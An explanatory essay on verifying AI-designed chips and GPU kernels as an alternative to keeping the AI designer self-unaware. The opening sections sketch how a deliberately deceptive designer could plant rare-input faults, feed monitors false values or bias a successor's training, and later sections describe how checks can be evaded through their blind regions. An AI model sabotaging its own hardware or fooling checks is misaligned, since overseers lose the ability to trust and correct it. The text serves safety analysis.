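# Output verification as a substitute for self-ignorance in AI-designed hardware and kernels

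## What self-ignorance is meant to prevent, and what checking offers instead

Output verification means checking a finished design against a statement of what it must do, before anyone builds or runs it. Chip makers have done this for decades because mistakes are expensive to fix once a chip is made. The practice may now have a second use, because AI systems have begun to propose circuits and low-level programs for the kind of machines they run on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that sped up the training of the language models it uses.

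In self-referential co-design, an engineer gives an AI system a circuit or program and asks for a faster one, which the system or its successor will later run on. Here, "the designer" means the AI system that proposes the design, whatever its internal workings.

Suppose an AI designer knew whose hardware it was designing and had aims that its makers did not share. It could design a multiplier that gives the wrong product for exactly one pair of numbers. Two 32-bit inputs allow 2^64 pairs (about 18 billion billion), so a test on random pairs would almost certainly miss the error, but anyone who knew the pair could trigger it at will. The designer could also weaken monitoring. Some monitors read a running model's intermediate values from memory, and the program that produces those values could write one version for the monitor and pass another to the next step of the calculation. Or the designer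 could influence how its successor learns. Training adjusts billions of weights by tiny amounts, so a routine that repeatedly rounds slightly upward in certain situations pushes the weights toward values that nobody chose. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that improve AI, describes work on kernels and chips as speeding up a fixed learning procedure by changing how its computation maps onto hardware. This assumes that the new design leaves the procedure unchanged, which someone has to check.

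These cases are hypothetical, and they all involve a designer that acts deliberately. A result that is wrong in rare cases does as much harm when the cause is an oversight, and oversights are presumably more common. For example, a program that processes a matrix in blocks of 128 rows may skip the last two rows when there are 130. Keeping the designer ignorant of itself does not prevent such oversights.

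### Kernels, circuits and specifications

*CompoundingKernel* (2026) defines a kernel as the program that runs one operation on a GPU, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI. The standard example is matrix multiplication. Suppose table A lists how many loaves, eggs and apples each customer wants, and table B lists what each item costs in each shop. Multiplying A by B gives a table C of every customer's bill in every shop, where each bill is a sum of quantities times prices. The entry in row i and column j of C is C_ij = Σ_k A_ik B_kj. In a large transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, such multiplications typically take 60 to 80% of GPU time, according to *AutoKernel* (2026), which presents an agent that rewrites kernels overnight.

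The writer of a kernel decides how to cut the tables into blocks that fit the chip's fast memory, what order to multiply them in, and how many digits to keep. These choices affect the speed, but the results should be the same up to rounding.

Hardware has its own layers of description. Chip designers write circuits as text, in a language such as Verilog, rather than drawing them, as SiliconANGLE (2025) explained in its report on AlphaEvolve. They usually work at register-transfer level (RTL), where the text describes registers, which hold a number from one tick of the chip's clock to the next, and the logic that computes their next contents. Software then translates the RTL into a netlist, which describes the same circuit as logic gates and the wires that connect them. A single line of RTL that adds two 32-bit numbers becomes about 160 gates in the simplest kind of adder. An AI designer can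 propose changes to the RTL or the netlist, and errors can enter either one.

Checking a design requires a specification, which states what the design must do. The specification may be a list of properties, for instance that two units never write to the same wire at once. It may also be a reference, a trusted implementation, usually slow and simple, that engineers compare with the new design. The agents in CompoundingKernel start each problem from a definition in PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks. The definition fixes what to compute but not how. *Sol-H3* (2026) applies the same distinction to a self-improving loop that makes a generative model run faster. The loop may change number formats, the boundaries between kernels and what stays in memory, but not the "contract" that these choices carry out. This restriction matters because a designer that could edit its own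 specification could pass any check.

### A designer with no idea of itself

One way to rule out deliberate sabotage is to make sure that the AI designer cannot tell when a design is for its own use. Steven Byrnes described the underlying idea in an early essay, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), which he labelled preliminary brainstorming. The essay discusses AI in general and does not mention chip design. Byrnes wanted an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, to learn a model of the world from data such as the contents of the internet. Nothing in that model would be specially marked as "me", "a part of me" or "a consequence of me".

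A system that is self-ignorant in this sense can still know a great deal. Byrnes imagines one that runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and has learned from news stories that an AI project uses that supercomputer. The system does not conclude that it is that project, because its model contains nothing for "itself" to refer to.

Byrnes thought that manipulation, deception and self-preservation were out of the question for such a system, because it cannot plan around the effects of its outputs if it does not know that it has outputs. He also thought it could help improve itself if people asked in the third person. In his image, they would hold up a giant mirror, tell the system that this is a self-unaware oracle, and ask how scientists might improve that type of system. A request for a better chip easily fits this pattern, since the operators can supply a circuit and ask how engineers might make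 it smaller, and the system treats that circuit as one among thousands.

In the discussion under the essay, one commenter granted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe if anyone could build it, but objected that "we have no idea how to do this". The commenter argued that it often helps a predictor to know that it affects the world, so training for good predictions may well produce the knowledge that the design is meant to exclude. The commenter also could not see how anyone would tell in advance whether a system was going to be self-unaware. After the exchange, Byrnes withdrew his claim about one of his three examples of suitable systems, an idealised predictor that searches through all computable explanations of its data. He reasoned that the search procedure may be simple, but it is much less obvious whether the predictor it finds is self-unaware, a concern that applies well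 beyond that example.

He put his own hope in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has certain properties. Programmers might label some variables as knowledge about the world and others as knowledge about the system, then prove that the two never mix. He admitted that he was still trying to understand how to program this separation, and whether a system could still have a strong model of the world with it in place.

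Another commenter doubted that harm requires self-knowledge. Evolution has no self-knowledge, yet it produces organisms that preserve themselves and gather resources. The commenter also recalled a program that won a contest by claiming so much memory that its rivals on the same machine had none left. Byrnes replied that an unaware system can stumble on a harmful trick and then repeat it, but cannot plan the trick from the start, and that only planning is unusually dangerous. That may be right about catastrophes in general, but for kernels, stumbling on an error without a plan is bad enough. AutoKernel's agent writes a candidate, measures it and keeps it only if it is an improvement, 300 to 400 times in a night. If 300 of those candidates were wrong, and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the check, at least one would pass on about one night in four.

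Within weeks, Byrnes superseded the first essay with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), in which he called self-unawareness entirely unnecessary for a safe oracle. He also suspected that cutting off a system's information about itself would make it worse at modelling the world, since it is useful to know how one came to believe something. He never said that self-ignorance would fail to protect if someone achieved it. He later added a note saying that he was no longer excited about the newer direction either.

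### Audits that the designer does not know

A separate argument for ignorance concerns the auditor's independence. Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made it in the "Less Independent Audits" section of *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine an AI system that designs the mass transit network of a new city. Engineers first test it on made-up city data, and it produces reasonable-looking plans, with metrics and arguments in their favour. The question is whether the engineers should now trust it with the real city.

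Whether a plan that looks good is likely to be good depends on what the system knows. If the system knows about transit but has no model of its judges, a transit plan that looks good probably does so because it is good. If the system also has a model of what people approve of, it may have fitted the plan to the judges. In that case, the engineers should expect to be fooled wherever a bad plan that looks good is easier to produce than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare a student who has studied the material with one who has studied past tests. The same mark is better evidence of knowledge in the first student than in the second. They express this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The more mutual information there is between the system's outputs and the auditing process, the less independent the audit is.

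Suppose, for illustration, that half of all designs are good and that every good design passes the audit. If one bad design in a hundred also passes, a design that passes has a 99% chance of being good (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01)). If the designer knows enough about the audit to get half of its bad designs through, that chance falls to 67% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5)), even though the audit procedure and the share of good designs are unchanged.

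Ignorance reduces this problem but does not remove it. When auditors reject a flawed design, engineers debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this process drifts toward designs that fool the audit. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this outside pressure weaker and less worrying than the pressure inside a system that models its judges while it works.

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is about models of humans, and it extends imperfectly to an automatic checker, such as a program that compares a kernel's output with a reference. A persuasive justification cannot affect such a program's result, which removes a good part of what troubled them. But the program draws its test inputs from fixed ranges and accepts rounding errors up to a fixed size. A designer that knows these limits can work out which wrong designs the program will accept.

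Knowledge of the checker is also different from self-knowledge. A designer may know that it is working on its own chip without knowing which inputs the test will use, or the reverse. Self-ignorance would remove one reason to cheat, but the independence of the audit depends on what the designer knows about the test. *CompoundingKernel* protects some of that independence. Its agents can read the web and a public wiki, but official scores never enter the search, and people decide which kernels go to the public leaderboard and when.

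### What a specification gives away

To keep an AI designer ignorant of itself, engineers have to hide what its designs are for, which is difficult when it designs hardware and kernels. Kumar and Garrabrant noticed the problem in a more general form, that even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about the people who set it and what they wanted.

A kernel specification reveals far more about its intended use. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026), a collection of kernel tasks for people and AI agents, draws its tasks from the language models DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The operations include attention, in which a transformer weighs the parts of its input against one another, and mixture-of-experts layers, which send each piece of input to a few of many subnetworks. Hardly anything except a neural network needs either operation. Each task definition also fixes certain matrix dimensions.

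Security researchers have measured how much such dimensions reveal. *Cache Telepathy* (2018) describes an attack in which a spy program on a shared processor watches a matrix library at work and infers the size of each multiplication. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, the method cut the possible architectures of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, from 5.4 trillion to 16. For ResNet-50, another such network, it cut them from 6 × 10^46 to 512. The spy program could watch the whole network run, whereas a kernel designer may see only one operation. But the designer is given the sizes directly, and *AutoKernel* goes beyond single operations by profiling a complete PyTorch model to find which kernels take the most time.

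Hiding the matrix sizes from the AI would hinder kernel design, because the best way to divide a matrix into blocks depends on them. Partial scrubbing also has a poor record. A commenter on Byrnes's essay had worked for a company that removed personal data from its advertising records to the legal standard, but later found it could still narrow any customer down to about three people.

How much the leaks matter depends on the kind of ignorance. The system Byrnes described could read all these clues, correctly conclude that a kernel belongs to a particular language model, and still not infer that it is itself that model. None of his commenters knew how to build such a system. Engineers can more easily withhold facts from an ordinary language model, but this is a weaker kind of ignorance. Such a model has probably read a good deal about language models and who makes them, so an attention layer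 with distinctive dimensions could be enough for it to infer what was withheld.

Checking the output requires no secrets of this kind. Google DeepMind reported that when AlphaEvolve proposed a change to an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips, the new circuit had to pass verification that it still computed the right results. Such a test examines only the circuit, so it applies equally to a saboteur's design and a careless one, and engineers can run it without knowing what the designer knows about itself. A check is "sound" if it lets no bad design through. In the invented numbers above, a sound check raises the probability to 100%, even for a designer that has studied the full audit. This is the basis for the substitution claim, which is that engineers who check every output well enough don't need to limit what the designer knows.

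## AI systems that already design the chips and kernels they run on

By 2022 NVIDIA had put AI-designed circuits into a commercial GPU, and Google and Meta now use language models to write kernels for the hardware that runs such models. Almost all the public evidence, including the figures for speedups and savings, comes from the companies themselves. In some of these projects the AI could only choose among correct designs, while in others it could write almost anything, but its output then had to pass a test.

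### Adders from a designer without language

*PrefixRL* (2022) presents a system that learned through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to design adders and similar circuits. To add two binary numbers, a circuit must determine at each position whether a carry arrives from the positions to the right. It can pass the carry along one position at a time, as people do on paper. This takes few gates but is slow, because the leftmost digit of a 64-bit sum can't be computed until the carry has passed through the other 63 positions. The circuit can also work out the carries for short groups of positions in parallel and then combine the groups, which is faster but takes more gates. Any valid grouping gives the same sum, just as (2 + 3) + (4 + 5) equals ((2 + 3) + 4) + 5. A diagram called a prefix graph records the grouping, and there are far too many possible graphs to try them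 all.

NVIDIA's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an AI agent that designs adders by editing a graph. The agent receives a grid showing which nodes are present, and each of its moves adds or removes one node. Software then "legalizes" the graph, repairing it so that it still computes a correct sum, and turns it into a circuit. A synthesis tool optimises the circuit and measures its area and delay. The agent's reward is the improvement in those two numbers. For 64-bit adders, training took over 32,000 GPU hours, and the best design used 25% less area than an adder from a leading commercial design tool at the same delay.

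NVIDIA says its Hopper GPU architecture contains nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. Rajarshi Roy, who co-wrote the company's post, tied the number to the H100 chip in a tweet quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA H100 GPU has nearly 13,000 AI-designed arithmetic circuits*. These are instances, so there may be far fewer distinct designs, each copied many times. Companies later trained many language models on the H100, and therefore on these circuits. NVIDIA does not claim that a later version of PrefixRL trained on them.

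PrefixRL is about as self-ignorant as a designer can be. It has no language or knowledge of the world, so nobody had to hide anything from it. Its adders are correct because legalization repairs every graph before the circuit exists, not because of this ignorance. Even an agent with full knowledge of Hopper could only have chosen among correct adders. The guarantee depends on the legalization software, the circuit generator and the synthesis tool, none of which the agent could change. NVIDIA's post does not mention a separate proof that the finished circuits were correct, though the company may well have run one.

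NVIDIA uses AI at five stages of chip design, including the verification of finished designs, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. This complicates the idea of substituting output verification for self-ignorance, because engineers who rely on an AI system's verdict also have to know how far they can trust that system.

### AlphaEvolve's kernels

AlphaEvolve uses general language models as its designers. In the May 2025 white paper, Google DeepMind describes how an engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a function that scores each new version. Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, propose edits to the marked parts. The system runs and scores the edited programs, stores the promising ones, and includes some of them in later prompts.

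The clearest case of an AI system designing what it runs on is a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule that chooses the size of the blocks into which the kernel cuts its matrices, and left the kernel's arithmetic unchanged. It tested each version on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. The engineers collected matrix sizes from people who used the kernel, gave half of them to AlphaEvolve to optimise for, and kept the other half to test whether the rule generalised. On average the kernel ran 23% faster than with the rule experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. If both figures describe the same workload, the kernel had taken up about 4 to 5% of the training time.

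Google DeepMind considers the result correct by construction, since the rule changes how the kernel divides the work but not the mathematical operation. PrefixRL has the same kind of guarantee, but here the designer was trained on a large part of the internet. The guarantee holds only if the kernel handles every block size properly, including the leftover rows at the edge of a matrix. Different block sizes can also change the order in which the kernel adds numbers, and therefore the rounding.

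AlphaEvolve had more freedom with FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention. It edited the intermediate code that Google's compiler produces when translating a program into machine instructions. Engineers rarely touch this code, which exists mainly for debugging. The white paper gives a speedup of 32% for the kernel and 15% for the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. Google DeepMind's announcement gives the kernel speedup as "up to" 32.5%.

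Because these edits could have changed the results, the system compared each one with the original code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. They could not have run the kernel on every input, so they must have reasoned about the code, but Google DeepMind does not explain whether they wrote a formal proof or read the code carefully. It is also unclear whether the kernel helps run the system that designed it. The kernel belongs to an unnamed transformer that runs on GPUs, and Google DeepMind describes future savings rather than a kernel already in use.

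### AlphaEvolve's circuits

Engineers gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, aiming to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption. People had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits.

For example, the product of two 4-bit numbers is at most 15 × 15 = 225, which fits in 8 bits. If a circuit stores the product in 10 bits, the top two are always zero, and an engineer can remove them without changing any result. But if another part of the chip can send in a 5-bit number, the product may reach 31 × 15 = 465, and the 8-bit version can give a wrong answer. Whether a bit is unnecessary therefore depends on every input that can reach the circuit. Chip engineers can settle this with equivalence checking, a proof that two circuits give the same outputs for every allowed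 input.

TPU designers confirmed that the rewrite was correct. Outsiders cannot repeat the check, because Google DeepMind does not name the "robust verification methods" that the circuit had to pass, and the white paper includes neither the circuit nor the size of the saving. The paper also reports that the synthesis tools, ordinary software that turns Verilog into gates, found the same improvement independently of Gemini. This is good evidence that the rewrite was correct, but it also suggests that the finished chip gained little, because the tools would have removed the bits anyway. Google DeepMind sees the value in finding the improvement earlier in the design process. The company integrated the change into a TPU that was then still in development.

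Google has since made larger claims. In *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, published in December 2025, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) credited AlphaEvolve with "more efficient arithmetic circuits", in the plural, for the next generation of TPUs. In May 2026, Google DeepMind called AlphaEvolve a regular tool for optimising TPU designs. It quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit so counterintuitive yet efficient that it went straight into the silicon of the next-generation TPUs. He described this as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". It is not clear whether he meant the circuit from 2025. That change simply removed unneeded bits, so "counterintuitive" would be an odd description of it.

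The 2026 account also doesn't name a check for the circuit. Google very probably ran one, since a faulty multiplier in a finished chip would be extremely expensive. But if the circuit really is counterintuitive, the kind of check matters more than it did in 2025, when an engineer could see why two bits that were always zero could be removed. An expert's approval is weaker evidence when it is hard to see why a design works, so an automatic proof becomes more important.

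### A better-documented check on TPU code

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong et al., 2026) explains more fully how Google engineers check AlphaEvolve's code. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. AlphaEvolve cut the time for one central operation from 10 to 4 milliseconds. The kernels have no evident role in training Gemini, so this is not self-referential co-design, though it again involves AlphaEvolve and TPUs.

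The test for that operation encrypts random inputs, runs the new code on them, decrypts the outputs and compares them with the expected answers. The test for a second encryption scheme used a hidden set of fixed inputs and outputs. A person then reviews the best program before merging it into the library. Gorantala and colleagues want to reduce this manual work with a program that checks whether the old and new code are equivalent, but they call that "currently an unsolved research problem".

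The largest single gain came when AlphaEvolve removed a conversion to 8-bit integers, which cut the running time from 6.29 to 3.35 milliseconds. The conversion was unnecessary because the data consisted of whole numbers from 0 to 255, which already fitted into the 16-bit format bf16. That format can represent every whole number up to 256 exactly, but not 257. Like the removal of bits from the TPU circuit, the edit is correct only as long as the rest of the program keeps the numbers within range, and random tests provide little evidence about inputs they never produce.

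### Meta's kernel writer

Meta's system can use the most varied set of language models. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper Meta revised in July 2026, describes a program that searches for fast kernels for NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and Meta's own MTIA chips. The program can use Claude 4.5, GPT-5, or Meta's own CWM and Llama models. Meta runs it continuously in production. *KernelEvolve* (2026), a post on Meta's engineering blog, adds that another AI system, which designs and runs experiments on advertising models, uses KernelEvolve for its kernels.

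Each candidate's score is the running time of the PyTorch version divided by that of the new kernel. A candidate that takes half as long scores 2, and one that fails the correctness check scores 0. The check runs both versions on the same inputs and accepts the kernel if the outputs agree within a tolerance. Meta reports that KernelEvolve produced passing kernels for 160 basic operations on all three types of chip and solved all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public test of kernel writing. Meta calls the results for the basic operations "100% correctness", but the kernels have only passed a finite number of tests.

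A kernel could also pass wrongly if the model made the same mistake in the kernel and in the reference, because their outputs would match. The file that KernelEvolve generates for each candidate contains the new kernel, the PyTorch reference, and the code that produces the test inputs. Separate software, which the language model does not write, runs the comparison. The paper does not make clear how far the model can alter the reference and the inputs, but Meta's rules for the model forbid "incomplete test coverage", which suggests that it has some part in the tests. Engineers can avoid this problem by locking the reference and the inputs before the model starts work.

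Most of the kernels serve models that recommend content or rank advertisements, and these models do not write kernels. Llama, however, can both drive KernelEvolve and run on the kernels it produces. Meta reports an attention kernel for Llama-3.1-8B that runs 4.6 times as fast as the PyTorch version. The check on that kernel was the same whether GPT-5 wrote it for another company's model or Llama wrote it for its own use.

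### What the designers could tell about their task

Google DeepMind's white paper does not include the prompts for the TPU circuit or the Gemini kernel. In the encryption project, the prompts described both the algorithm and the chip. If the prompts for the TPU circuit were similar, the Gemini models could have worked out that they were improving the kind of chip that trains Gemini. Working this out would not mean they treated the design as their own, and Google DeepMind does not report testing whether they did.

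Withholding such information would have led to worse results. AlphaEvolve did significantly worse on two mathematical tasks when Google DeepMind removed the problem-specific context from its prompts. At Meta, the language models' training data contained almost nothing about the company's MTIA chips. Without the chip's documentation, the models wrote ordinary GPU code that failed to compile or gave wrong results. *KernelEvolve* therefore retrieves the relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Neither finding shows that a designer needs to know about itself.

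| System and artifact | Route back to the designer | Published check | Could the designer tell what it was for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's PrefixRL: adders and similar circuits | Indirect: later AI systems train on the H100 | Software repairs every graph before it becomes a circuit | No: it received only a grid and rewards |
| Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve: block sizes for a matrix kernel | Direct: the kernel trains Gemini | Correct by construction | Probably, but the prompts are not public |
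| AlphaEvolve: FlashAttention code | Unclear: the transformer has no public name | Random inputs, then confirmation by experts | Probably that it was attention, perhaps not for which model |
| AlphaEvolve: TPU circuit of 2025 | Through TPUs that train or run later Gemini models | TPU designers and an unnamed verification method | Probably, but the prompts are not public |
| AlphaEvolve: "counterintuitive" TPU circuit of 2026 | Through TPUs that train or run later Gemini models | None named | Unknown |
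| *KernelEvolve*: kernels for Meta's models | Only where Llama writes kernels for Llama | Comparison with PyTorch on test inputs, within a tolerance | Often in part: prompts can include chip documents and Meta's code |

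## When a check holds whatever the designer knows

Passing the same check can be strong evidence for one designer's work and weak evidence for another's. Meta tests kernels by GPT-5 and Llama in the same way, but a pass means less for a model that tends to make mistakes the test does not detect. Some checks do not have this weakness, and a short formula shows which ones.

### How far to trust an accepted design

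Let C be the set of correct designs, meaning those that give the right result for every allowed input. Let A be the set of designs that the check accepts. A probability distribution q describes the designer: for any set of designs, q gives the chance that the next proposal falls in that set. What the designer knows and wants can change q, but it has no other way into the calculation. The probability that an accepted design is correct is then

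P(correct given accepted) = q(A ∩ C) / q(A)

where A ∩ C contains the designs that are both accepted and correct.

If the check is sound, A lies inside C, so A ∩ C is A. The ratio is then 1 for any designer that ever gets a design accepted, regardless of its knowledge or goals.

A single wrong design in A removes this guarantee. A designer that proposes only that design gets a ratio of 0, one that proposes only correct designs gets 1, and one that mixes the two can get any value in between.

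Suppose a designer makes 1,000 proposals, 100 of them faulty. The check accepts all 900 correct designs and misses 16.9% of the faulty ones, the rate that *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found for a standard kernel test. If the misses are random, about 17 faulty designs get through, and 98.2% of the accepted designs are correct (900 / 916.9). But if all 100 faulty designs are in the check's blind region, the set of wrong designs that it accepts, every proposal passes and only 90% of the accepted designs are correct, the same share as before the check. If the designer proposes only designs from the blind region, the check accepts all 1,000 and none is correct.

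The first of these results follows from a rule that Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives for any solver whose answers go through a verifier. Write p for the share of proposals that are correct, β for the chance that the check accepts a correct one, and α for the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted designs that are correct is pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α). A pass therefore multiplies the odds of correctness by β/α. In the example, it multiplies the starting odds of 9 to 1 by 1/0.169, or about 5.9, which gives about 53 to 1. Aksu assumes that the check's errors are independent of the designer's, and a designer that aims for the blind region violates that assumption.

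### The miss rate depends on the designer

α varies between designers even when none of them aims to deceive. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 language models on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, and used a much larger set of tests to find wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Perhaps stronger models make subtler mistakes. Whatever the reason, a check's miss rate has to be measured separately for each model.

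Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, nevertheless found that, among solutions that had passed the original tests, those of weaker models were wrong more often. The formula reconciles the two findings. Suppose, for illustration, that the weak model solves 10% of the problems and the strong one 90%, and that the tests accept every correct solution. With Iyengar's miss rates, about 88% of the weak model's accepted solutions are correct, against 97% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes far fewer errors, even though the tests miss a larger share of them.

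The reassuring result of the worked example reverses on hard problems. If only one proposal in 100 is correct and the check still misses 16.9% of faults, just 5.6% of the accepted designs are correct. By Iyengar's formula, an engineer who keeps the first accepted design has a 4.8% chance of a correct one after at most ten attempts, and no number of attempts can raise that chance above 5.6%. Further attempts mostly make it more likely that some design passes, right or wrong. This matters for agents such as AutoKernel, which try hundreds of candidates in a night.

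Generated kernels can be much further from the random case than the 98.2% suggests. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that a stricter check rejected 1,487 of 2,472 kernels that a standard benchmark had accepted. If all those rejections were right, at most about 40% of the kernels the benchmark accepted were correct.

### Guarantees against every designer

Theorists who study proofs define soundness without reference to who wrote the proof or why. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), a verifier is sound if it rejects every incorrect solution to every problem. *Proof of All* (2019) likewise says that in systems where the verifier asks random questions, the verifier has to trust only its own knowledge and randomness, even if the prover is all-powerful.

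Such systems usually allow a small chance of error. According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, a verifier that accepts any false proof with probability below one half can repeat its check σ times to reduce the error probability to 2^−σ. The bound covers every false proof, including the one most likely to be accepted.

Matrix multiplication has a simple check of this kind, known as Freivalds's algorithm. If an untrusted kernel has filled in the earlier table of every customer's bill in every shop, the checker tosses a coin for each shop and keeps the shops that come up heads. For each customer, it adds up the claimed bills in those shops. It then computes the same total from the original prices and quantities, by adding up those shops' prices for each item, multiplying by the quantity the customer wants, and summing over the items. If a bill is wrong,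 including its shop changes the gap between that customer's two totals. Whatever the other coins show, the totals can therefore match for at most one result of that shop's coin, so the checker misses the error at most half the time. After 20 rounds with fresh coin tosses, the chance of a miss is below one in a million. This assumes exact arithmetic, which most kernels do not use, and it checks one finished table rather than the kernel that produced it.

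Ordinary random testing offers no such bound, because a designer can build a multiplier that fails on only one pair of inputs. Each run of Freivalds's check catches any wrong product with a probability of at least one half, unless the designer knows the coin tosses in advance.

A check with a tiny chance of error still differs from a sound one in the formula. If a designer proposes only wrong results, every result that passes is wrong, so the ratio is 0 however small α is. The bound limits how often wrong results pass. With 20 rounds per result, the chance that at least one of 400 wrong results passes in a night is at most 0.04%.

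A sound check may also reject good designs. In Aksu's formula, setting α to 0 leaves pβ / pβ, which is 1 for any β above zero. A check that accepts only one correct design in ten is therefore as safe as one that accepts them all. Engineers keep the old design and miss the extra speed or smaller chip area that the rejected designs would have given them. Stroebl and colleagues regard such rejections as the lesser problem, because one can usually generate more candidates until a correct one passes. The rejections can become a safety problem if impatient engineers loosen the check or bypass it.

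### Five conditions for the substitution

Output verification can replace self-ignorance only if the formula's assumptions hold, and each of them can fail. Let S be the set of designs that satisfy the written specification. A sound check keeps A inside S, and a good specification keeps S inside C. The formula also requires that A stay fixed while the designer chooses q, that people use the same design they checked, and that all correct designs be equally good.

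1. **The check is sound.** Failure: a random test passes a multiplier that is wrong for one pair of numbers.
2. **The specification says what is wanted.** Failure: a specification for sorting asks only for ascending order, so a program that always returns zeros satisfies it.
3. **The designer cannot influence the check.** Failure: a generated kernel overwrites the reference's answers before the comparison.
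4. **The artifact checked is the artifact used.** Failure: engineers test a kernel, then recompile it with settings that allow less exact arithmetic.
5. **The remaining choice among correct designs is harmless.** Failure: a correct encryption circuit draws more power whenever a bit of the secret key is 1.

*Program Correctness through Self-Certification* gives the sorting example and describes programs that justify each result they produce. A full specification also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input. The program can supply a certificate for this, which lists each output number's position in the input. If the input is 3, 1, 2 and the output is 1, 2, 3, the certificate is 2, 3, 1. A short validator checks that the output is in order, that each number matches the input at the listed position, and that no position occurs twice. The same validator works for every sorting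 program because the certificate depends only on the specification.

This means people have to trust only a simple program instead of a complicated one, and they can formally prove the simple one correct. Proving the complicated program itself can take a lot of work. In the article's example, a proof for a 1,000-line compiler optimisation took 10,000 lines and more than a person-year. But a certificate covers only one run, so a kernel that runs millions of times would need millions of checks.

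Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* has a similar aim for machine code from an untrusted source. The host, which is the computer that will run the code, publishes a safety policy, and the producer attaches a proof that the code obeys it. The host works out from the code itself what must be proved, checks the proof, and loads that same code. A proof about some other program therefore fails, which helps with the fourth condition. If someone tampers with the code and it still passes, the altered code is safe too. Necula prefers this to cryptographic signatures, which show only who produced the code, because even a trusted person can make a mistake or act maliciously.

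His main example also shows how much depends on the second condition. The code adds up the integers in a list, and the policy requires that it read only permitted memory and return an integer. A program that returns 0 for every list would obey this policy. A specification whose assumptions contradict each other is even weaker, because it applies to no input and every design therefore satisfies it. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, treat such vacuous problems, along with formal statements that do not match the intended ones, as reasons to doubt the reported success rates of AI systems that write mathematical proofs.

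Soundness depends on the checking software as well as its mathematics. Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, relies on a small trusted program to accept or reject each proof. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a talk about Lean, warns that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut" and calls the soundness of this program essential for AI safety. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a public wager, mentions soundness bugs that OpenAI reported to Lean's developers, and one of the bettors finds it unclear whether OpenAI found all of them deliberately. One remedy is to run several independently written checkers, such as the C++, Rust and Lean versions listed in a presentation by Lean (2026). Disagreement between them can expose a bug, but not one that they all share.

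The first condition is much harder to meet when the checker is a language model. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that when a problem is near the limit of the model's competence, it may miss flawed arguments and reject sound ones. An AI reviewer can still find errors, but the designer's knowledge still matters even when the reviewer approves the work.

### Self-knowledge and checker-knowledge

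When the check is imperfect, the formula depends on how much of q lies in the blind region. Checker-knowledge lets a designer predict which wrong designs will pass, and so find that region on purpose. Self-knowledge, which lets a designer tell that a design is for its own use, matters only indirectly, for example by giving it a motive to look for the region.

A saboteur that recognises its own chip but knows nothing about the test has no special advantage in getting faults past it. A designer with no concept of itself, however, may have learned what the test overlooks by being rewarded for passing. Its accepted designs could then easily be worse than the saboteur's, even though it has no motive for sabotage.

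A designer may need to know very little about a check to evade it. If it knows only that engineers test random inputs, it can infer that a sufficiently rare fault will almost certainly survive. Any capable language model could work this out, so hiding the exact test inputs does not protect against such faults. Freivalds's check leaves much less to hide. The designer can know the whole method, provided that the checker chooses its random values after receiving the result. This is far easier to arrange than hiding from a designer what its kernels are for.

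With a sound check, neither kind of knowledge affects whether an accepted design is correct. Self-knowledge can still affect which correct design the engineers receive, because q also describes the designer's choices within C. A designer that recognises its own hardware might prefer one correct circuit over another for reasons its makers do not share. A check that tests only for correctness would accept either circuit.

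## Proving two circuits equivalent

When an AI system rewrites a circuit that engineers already trust, the old circuit can serve as the specification. An equivalence checker then either proves that the two circuits give the same outputs for every allowed input, or finds an input on which they differ. This is the closest thing hardware engineers have to a sound check, and the result does not depend on who or what wrote the new circuit.

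### A multiplier with a missing bit

A circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers, each between 0 and 3, needs four output bits because the largest product is 3 × 3 = 9, or 1001 in binary. The next largest product is 6, which fits in three bits. If an AI designer removes the highest output bit to save area, the circuit outputs 001, or 1, for 3 × 3. It is still right for the other 15 input pairs, so five random tests have a 72% chance of missing the error ((15/16)^5).

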